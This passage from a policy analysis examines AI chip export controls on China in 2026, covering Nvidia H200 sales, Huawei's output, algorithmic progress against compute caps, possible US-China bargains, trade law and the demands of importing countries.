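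Most of the missing chips turned up in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, puts the stock there at about 600,000 H200s. Their combined computing power is roughly two-thirds of what Huawei will produce in 2026. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

One explanation is that Chinese buyers now trust domestic chips. Huawei claims that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but this is its own estimate. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who think Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle much of the work of running finished models. But prices show that demand for Nvidia's chips is strong. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million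 yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times as much as a year earlier.

The American licence conditions are another possible cause. They add cost and delay, which may be why so few chips moved in the first half of the year, but they explain much less about chips that have already reached Hong Kong.

Beijing also has to approve the imports. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of the chips for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies still had to keep most of the chips the US had licensed them to buy outside mainland China.

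McGuire reads Beijing's motives differently. He thought China was almost certainly bargaining for better chips when it turned away the weaker H20 in 2025. If so, the tactic worked, because Trump then offered the H200. But China held back most of those too. It may be waiting for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but a simpler explanation is that the government wants enough foreign chips to keep its best developers going and wants to reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November without giving a reason, so Beijing's motives may not be tested again soon.

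### Do controls speed up substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Huawei customers it could not have won by itself. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to make Huawei's Ascend chips work. Its engineers find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and the next customer has an easier time. Nvidia built much of its lead this way, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, although the process is only beginning. After the American rule on remote access in November 2026, a Chinese government adviser welcomed the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had used a version of the critics' argument when he lobbied Trump to allow H200 sales.

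Defenders reply that Beijing had made up its mind long before. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and a year later its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components by 2025. On this view, China would have tried to replace Nvidia in any case, and the controls have made it slower. McGuire points out that SMIC is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation and that Huawei's 2026 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C they follow. (The defenders' dates need one correction. The United States had already restricted Huawei in 2019 and 2020, so what China did just before 2022 was partly a response to earlier controls.)

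A ban on finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on lithography machines and memory limits what Huawei can sell them. A government that wanted to slow China's switch to its own chips as much as possible would therefore sell the chips and withhold the machines. The United States more or less tried this from January 2026, but China frustrated the plan by keeping the chips out.

That episode favours the defenders of controls, since China went on protecting its own industry after the United States relaxed the ban. But it isn't conclusive, because American rules had changed so often that China may have been guarding against the next ban. If so, the continued protection was itself an effect of the controls.

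Products that the United States and its allies do not restrict could provide better evidence. If Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones just as fast for these products, industrial policy would be the main cause. Hybrid bonders, which join one chip directly on top of another, are a useful case because they are mostly uncontrolled. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one type, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own bonder in March 2026. Chinese firms evidently buy foreign machines when they can while also developing replacements. One product over two years proves little, but researchers could make the same comparison across all kinds of chipmaking equipment.

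Ascend production in 2027 will test the claim that controls have set China back by years. If production falls once the foreign memory runs out, the controls on memory are working much as Epoch supposes. If it keeps growing on Chinese memory, Epoch and McGuire have underestimated Chinese industry, as most forecasters did for 2025.

For now, China's own chips are in short supply. DeepSeek and other buyers must wait more than a year for the latest ones, and SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to use Huawei's chips but also made Huawei less able to supply them, and so far the second effect is larger.

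### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Controls also weaken as training methods improve, because training the same model takes less computation. MIRI's drafts try to address this by restricting research. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. If it falls to a sixth each year, the model would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long 10,000 H100s would need for the run at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers.

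| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 117 days |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 20 days |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 hours |

To keep banning the same model, members would have to lower the limit as fast as the computing needed to train it falls, and they don't know that rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known estimate, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year. These figures mostly concern the first stage of training, and the gains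 from later techniques, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, are harder to measure.

The rate may also depend on how much computing a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the main innovations one by one at small scale and found that they explained only a small part of the total gain. Most of the total gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Developers with few chips would then benefit less from new methods than those with many. A limit on small training runs might hold for longer than the table suggests, and a country short of chips could not count on algorithms to catch up.

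A rival also has to keep pace with the leaders, who use the same improved methods on more chips. By McGuire's figures, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a developer's chip supply is frozen for three years while methods improve threefold a year, its next model benefits from 27 times as much effective computing as its last. The leader's computing also grows 74-fold in that time, so its next model benefits from about 2,000 times as much. The frozen developer passes any fixed danger level within its 27-fold gain, but falls 74 times further behind the leader.

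Mass use of AI adds to the demand for chips, because each answer from a model takes some computing and people tend to request more answers as they get cheaper. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a single site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the number of 950DTs that Epoch estimates Huawei will make in 2026. Rented chips abroad supply nearly a third of the computing power available to Chinese firms. When the November rule threatened that supply, Tencent warned that its next model could take longer, and Alibaba warned that it might build fewer data centres. These warnings suggest that better algorithms have not made chips unimportant.

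### The case against chips as the point of control

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the broadest case against relying on chip controls. It argues that smuggling is too profitable to stop, and that hardware no longer determines who has the best models because developers increasingly improve them through better design. It adds that countries gain from AI by using it throughout the economy, for which small, cheap models are often enough. Its main example is DeepSeek, which despite the controls released a highly competitive model priced far below those of its American rivals.

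DeepSeek is an ambiguous example, because it trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips and has repeatedly named access to computing as its biggest constraint. Chatham House accepts that controls limit the computing available to Chinese companies. It proposes governing in layers instead: limits on training compute, restrictions on what users may ask a model to do and on what scale, and identity checks for cloud customers. At least two of these still work through data centres full of chips. The proposal is best read as a case for supplementing chip controls, and that case is convincing.

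A narrower objection is that controls on AI chips are a poor way to keep them from the Chinese armed forces, even though military power is the official reason for the American rules. Armies keep missiles and aircraft for decades, and many of these weapons run on chips that SMIC could make years ago. AI could still matter a great deal for analysing intelligence, planning operations and attacking computer networks, but an army may need only a few thousand good chips for such work, and smugglers have brought many times that number into China. The controls can do more to limit how much AI the whole country can develop and use, but this would affect its military strength only slowly and indirectly.

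Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the other aim, limiting dangerous AI everywhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call this approach non-proliferation and argue that it cannot last. The knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to watch more and more people, and watch them more closely. Even if this worked, a world that relied on a few licensed developers would be badly prepared when one of them failed or a model leaked. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient by placing defences where attacks do their harm. For instance, email providers can filter fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

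The table above supports their point about cost. A ban that stops a 117-day training run today may have to stop a 4-day run three years from now. Another advantage of resilience is that it needs no agreement with China. But it can be too slow. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but vaccines against a new disease take months to make and distribute, and some attacks may leave no time to adapt. Even a temporary limit would help if governments used the time to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want, though the two might answer that governments rarely feel the need to build them once a ban is in place.

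Their argument has little bearing on a supplier club, which only has to keep one country behind.

### What a Chinese supplier does to each kind of agreement

A supplier club weakens as a supplier outside it grows, as happened to the missile regime when its former targets began to sell. For the chip trade this is still some way off. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, Huawei has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it cannot meet demand at home, though it may sell small quantities to countries in urgent need. McGuire estimates that the 35,000 Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had as much computing power as half of Huawei's production that year. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia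 may be making by 2028, so most countries would still have to buy from the club.

To stay effective, the club would have to watch for ways around its equipment controls. Huawei cannot print finer circuits, so from 2030 it plans to stack one layer of processor on another in its Ascend chips, a method it calls LogicFolding. Nvidia expects to stack denser chips two years earlier, so LogicFolding would not necessarily close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. But most of the machines for making a two-layer stack are not controlled, and one of the most important suppliers, EV Group, is in Austria. No plan for a chip club names Austria as a founding member.

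A treaty to limit dangerous AI, by contrast, could not work with a chip supplier outside it, even at today's volumes. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, on paper the equivalent of 88,000 H100s, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks at half its peak speed. It would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty in about three hours. Poor software might double those times, but the treaty would still need China as a party, with inspectors at SMIC and CXMT as well as at TSMC and SK Hynix.

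Chinese production also reduces what such a treaty can offer China. Access to foreign chips is worth most while China's own are scarce. By the early 2030s, when the slower verification hardware might be ready, China may need foreign chips much less.

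## Which governments would sign, and on what terms?

No government will agree to a treaty whose purpose is to deny it chips. Suppliers can try to keep chips from China without its signature, but a treaty to limit dangerous AI everywhere would need it. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) argued that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help build such a system while US export controls targeted China. The United States would have to offer China something in return for signing, and countries that import chips would also have demands.

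### Three possible bargains

| Bargain | What the United States gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in return for inspection | Its policy of denying China the best chips | Secrecy about its data centres |
| Equal limits on both | Much of the advantage of having more chips | The chance to overtake |
| A slower pace for both | Speed, while China's chip industry grows | Rapid catching up |

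The first bargain is worth less to China the more chips it can make at home. In the earlier treaty example, a country gained 10 from access to foreign supply and lost 3 from the treaty's duties. If Chinese chips could provide 60% of that benefit, access would still be worth 4, and China would gain by joining. But a rival will probably lose more by admitting inspectors than an ordinary buyer would, and if the duties took away 5, the offer would fail. China has also kept out most of the H200s it could already buy, so the United States would probably have to offer better chips.

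A less demanding version would let Chinese companies rent monitored chips in third countries. Inspectors would not have to enter China, and data centre operators could cut off customers who broke the rules. Chinese firms already depend heavily on chips rented abroad, and the American remote-access rule of November 2026 put that supply in doubt, so Washington could offer to restore it. Beijing would still dislike having its companies depend on data centres that Washington could close to them.

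Equal limits could mean a common ceiling or equal percentage cuts, and the two would have different effects. Suppose American companies have 100 units of AI computing power and Chinese companies have 10. A common ceiling of 50 would halve the American total and let China's grow fivefold. If each side instead gave up a fifth, they would have 80 and 8, and the United States would keep its tenfold lead. The United States, Britain and Japan faced a similar choice in 1922, when they fixed the tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smaller share but came to resent it, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A cap on the size of training runs, as in MIRI's draft, avoids arguments about ratios, but it rules out one of the main uses of a larger stock of chips.

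Under the third bargain, the United States and China would slow the growth of their largest training runs for a few years. They could easily reverse this, so neither would risk much by trying it. But Huawei and SMIC would keep improving in the meantime, and the United States would probably want to count the chips they made. Beijing would then have to open the factories it most wants to protect to inspectors.

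### When rivals accept limits

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, explains the success or failure of past agreements by how much governments wanted them and how feasible they were. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, including the harm it does to civilians and the instability it causes. Nuclear weapons are far worse than chemical weapons, but the ban on chemical weapons got much further than nuclear disarmament because chemical weapons are less useful. Feasibility depends on whether the rules are clear, whether governments can follow them and verify compliance, and how many countries have to agree.

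Lamberth and Scharre wrote about military AI in general. Applied to AI chips, their conditions give a mixed result:

| Condition | How AI chips fare |
|---|---|
| Low military value compared with the harm | Badly, because both governments expect military and economic gains |
| A clear rule | Partly, because a TPP threshold is precise but soon outdated |
| Governments able to comply | Partly, because smugglers can break the rule without their government's consent |
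| Each side able to check the other | Partly, because inspectors could count chips but could not yet be sure what they compute |
| Few countries needed | Fairly well, because two countries lead in AI and a handful supply the equipment |

The first condition is the greatest obstacle, but it does not always prevent agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles several times, although both considered them indispensable. Those agreements capped numbers and left each side with enough weapons to deter the other. By analogy, the two governments would find it easier to accept a limit on the number of chips than a ban on advanced AI.

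Accidental breaches can also destroy an agreement. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. A smuggler who moved thousands of chips without their own government's knowledge could provoke a similar reaction, so the parties would need a quick way to explain such incidents.

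Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who point out that the openness needed to prove compliance can also reveal a country's weaknesses. A register of large data centres, for example, would help an enemy choose targets.

Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal form matters little and that governments comply mainly because they expect rivals to answer a breach in kind. They cite a study of 48 wars that found unilateral restraint to be rare. That evidence comes from wartime, but the point applies to chips. China has nothing to gain from restraint under an agreement that merely denies it chips, whereas equal limits would let each side threaten to resume what it had given up.

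Anna Péczeli, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gives legal form more weight, arguing in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024) that without a legal framework it is hard to share sensitive information, inspect sites or settle disputes. Informal agreements are faster to reach and easier to change, but governments can drop them more easily. The two positions are compatible if the form depends on the task. Governments can exchange warnings about accidents under a political promise, but inspectors in a data centre need a legal right to enter and rules for protecting secrets. Péczeli considers AI mostly unsuited to formal arms control and would restrict its most destabilising uses, such as cyber attacks on the systems that command nuclear weapons, rather than its development.

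### What does China ask for?

China objects to supplier clubs in principle. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November 2026. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines, VOA reported.

China has made the same argument at the United Nations. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The resolution defended developing countries' access to technology and urged governments not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. A follow-up passed in 2022 over similar opposition. Neither resolution is binding, and fewer than half of the UN's 193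 members voted for the first. China had more success in July 2024 with a resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, probably because it required little of any country.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. China presented it as a place to share technology and agree on common rules, especially with developing countries. Such a body could keep a chip registry, but the proposal did not give it inspectors or any power to allocate chips.

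China also restricts exports. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new American chip rules. It suspended the ban under a trade truce in November 2025. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension, which now expires with other parts of the truce on 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. These restrictions make it hard to see China's objection to export controls as a matter of principle alone. Its minerals also give it something to trade in negotiations, since it produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips and military equipment.

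The two governments could promise to supply each other, one with chips and the other with minerals. Each could respond to a breach by stopping its own deliveries, the kind of reciprocity that Lamberth and Scharre consider essential. But this exchange would only secure trade and would not limit what anyone did with the chips.

Beijing may value a freeze on new American restrictions more than a treaty. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Beijing was trying to forestall further tariffs and export controls. When Washington restricted remote access in November, China's Commerce Ministry complained that this violated understandings between the two presidents. A written agreement would at least show what each side had promised.

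### Would trade law stand in the way?

Export controls on both chips and minerals appear to conflict with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of its main agreement on goods forbids members to limit exports through bans, quotas or licences, though it permits export taxes. Members must also treat all other members alike. In 2014 WTO judges ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum.

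Governments usually defend export controls with the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in certain situations, including trade that directly or indirectly supplies armed forces, and a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government alone decides whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the restriction had a plausible connection to it. In December 2022, panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency.

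In the same month China requested WTO consultations, the compulsory first stage of a dispute, over the American chip controls. The United States answered that the WTO was the wrong place to settle national security questions. By the end of 2024 China had not asked for a panel to hear the case, and no ruling has followed. A victory might achieve little, because the United States could leave the case unresolved by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to work since December 2019. China may also be reluctant to win on reasoning that others could use against its own mineral controls.

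A treaty would reduce the legal risk. States that had accepted its trade restrictions would have little reason to complain about them, though a WTO member outside the treaty could still bring a case. A UN Security Council decision would offer more protection, since Article XXI also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace. But China and the United States could each veto it. Article XXI's security exception is harder to invoke when a government relaxes its controls for money. If Washington collects a quarter of the value of H200s bound for China, another government can argue that the policy is commercial.

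### Who can commit the United States?

Under the American constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but in 1999 only 48 senators voted for the nuclear test ban treaty.

An executive agreement can also bind the United States internationally, without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Some of these agreements rest on a law that both houses pass by simple majority, as the 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles did. Others rest on powers the president already has. The president could probably promise to license chips without a new vote, because Congress has already given the executive branch authority over export licences. The proposed AI Overwatch Act, however, would temporarily rule out licences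 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Limits on what American companies may train at home would almost certainly need a new law.

Executive agreements are also easier to abandon. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement on the president's authority in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026. China would have to plan for similar reversals in a chip agreement.

The Trump administration is divided over chip sales to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours them, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On 20 November 2026 President Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own. Bessent played down the disagreement that day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed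 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading supporter of sales to China who had resigned as chief executive.

An International Crisis Group analyst said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Democrats were signalling they would push for tighter controls on advanced AI chips after new members of Congress take office in January. A promise to sell China better chips would therefore face opposition in Congress as well as in the cabinet.

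Trump prefers to deal with one government at a time. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the results of his May visit to Beijing as a consensus between the two presidents. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the United States had hollowed out the agenda of the G20, the group of large economies. At the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump's position is a clearer obstacle to a world AI body than to a US-China agreement.

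### What did Trump and Xi agree in 2026?

The two presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their public commitments on AI are short:

| Outcome | Who announced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Not yet operational in mid-November |
| More cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control | China, 19 November | Specific measures |
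| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | A written text, definitions and monitoring |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November | Content and timetable |

The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel is meant to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that in mid-November the United States and China still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

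Bessent first said the military understanding was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said it was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, which is much narrower. Neither version appears in a written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding.

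Although Trump had long argued that regulation would help China lead in AI, he promised "joint guardrails" the day after the Shenzhen talks, without giving details.

None of the public accounts describes an agreement on chips. A separate declaration, also on 19 November, by Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, covered UN reform, energy, international courts and nuclear war, according to STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026). The American remote-access rule had appeared three days earlier. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it.

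The presidents will probably meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026).

Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control often builds on earlier agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a partial nuclear test ban. The hotline may not have helped bring about the ban, because the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a reason to want the two agreements. Even if it didn't lead to a larger agreement, a working incident channel could let governments explain a smuggling case before the other side treated it as cheating.

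### What would importing countries ask for?

A supplier club divides countries into those that have advanced AI chips and those that must ask for them. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it divided countries in a similar way. Chinese scholars raise the same objection to current American policy in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). They argue that the global permit rule, which Washington drafted and withdrew in March, could have sent American officials into foreign data centres to inspect servers and read operating logs. Companies might also have had to disclose their customers and the design of their models. In the scholars' view, this would have made a data centre in Europe or Southeast Asia something like an American "enclave".

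The scholars have an obvious interest in this comparison, and the rule never took effect. But the US government has attached similar terms to individual deals. The United Arab Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, a sum few other countries could offer.

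Importers would first want a treaty to guarantee their supply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to share equipment did not stop exporters from adding conditions later, so importers would have reason to ask for specific commitments, such as a minimum quantity of chips or rented computing time at normal prices. They would also want a list of permitted grounds for refusing a sale and a way to appeal refusals.

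Inspections would have to apply to suppliers as well. During the nuclear negotiations, West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their industries while American competitors escaped them. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to admit international inspectors to American nuclear sites without direct military importance. An equivalent offer for commercial data centres would address much of the complaint about unequal treatment and expose few American military secrets, though American companies would worry about their trade secrets.

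The United States currently offers importers a way to obtain chips but no right to them. Under the American AI Exports Program, which entered a new phase in March 2026, groups of American companies can propose complete packages of chips, storage, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. On 20 November Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. If he does, importers will lose investment they had hoped for and have more reason to seek guarantees, or to buy from China once it has chips to spare.

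Importers would want different treaties. The Emirates can pay for special terms and might lose by accepting the same rules as everyone else. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which came under new American licence requirements in November, have more to gain from fixed rules, provided the rules guarantee them chips.
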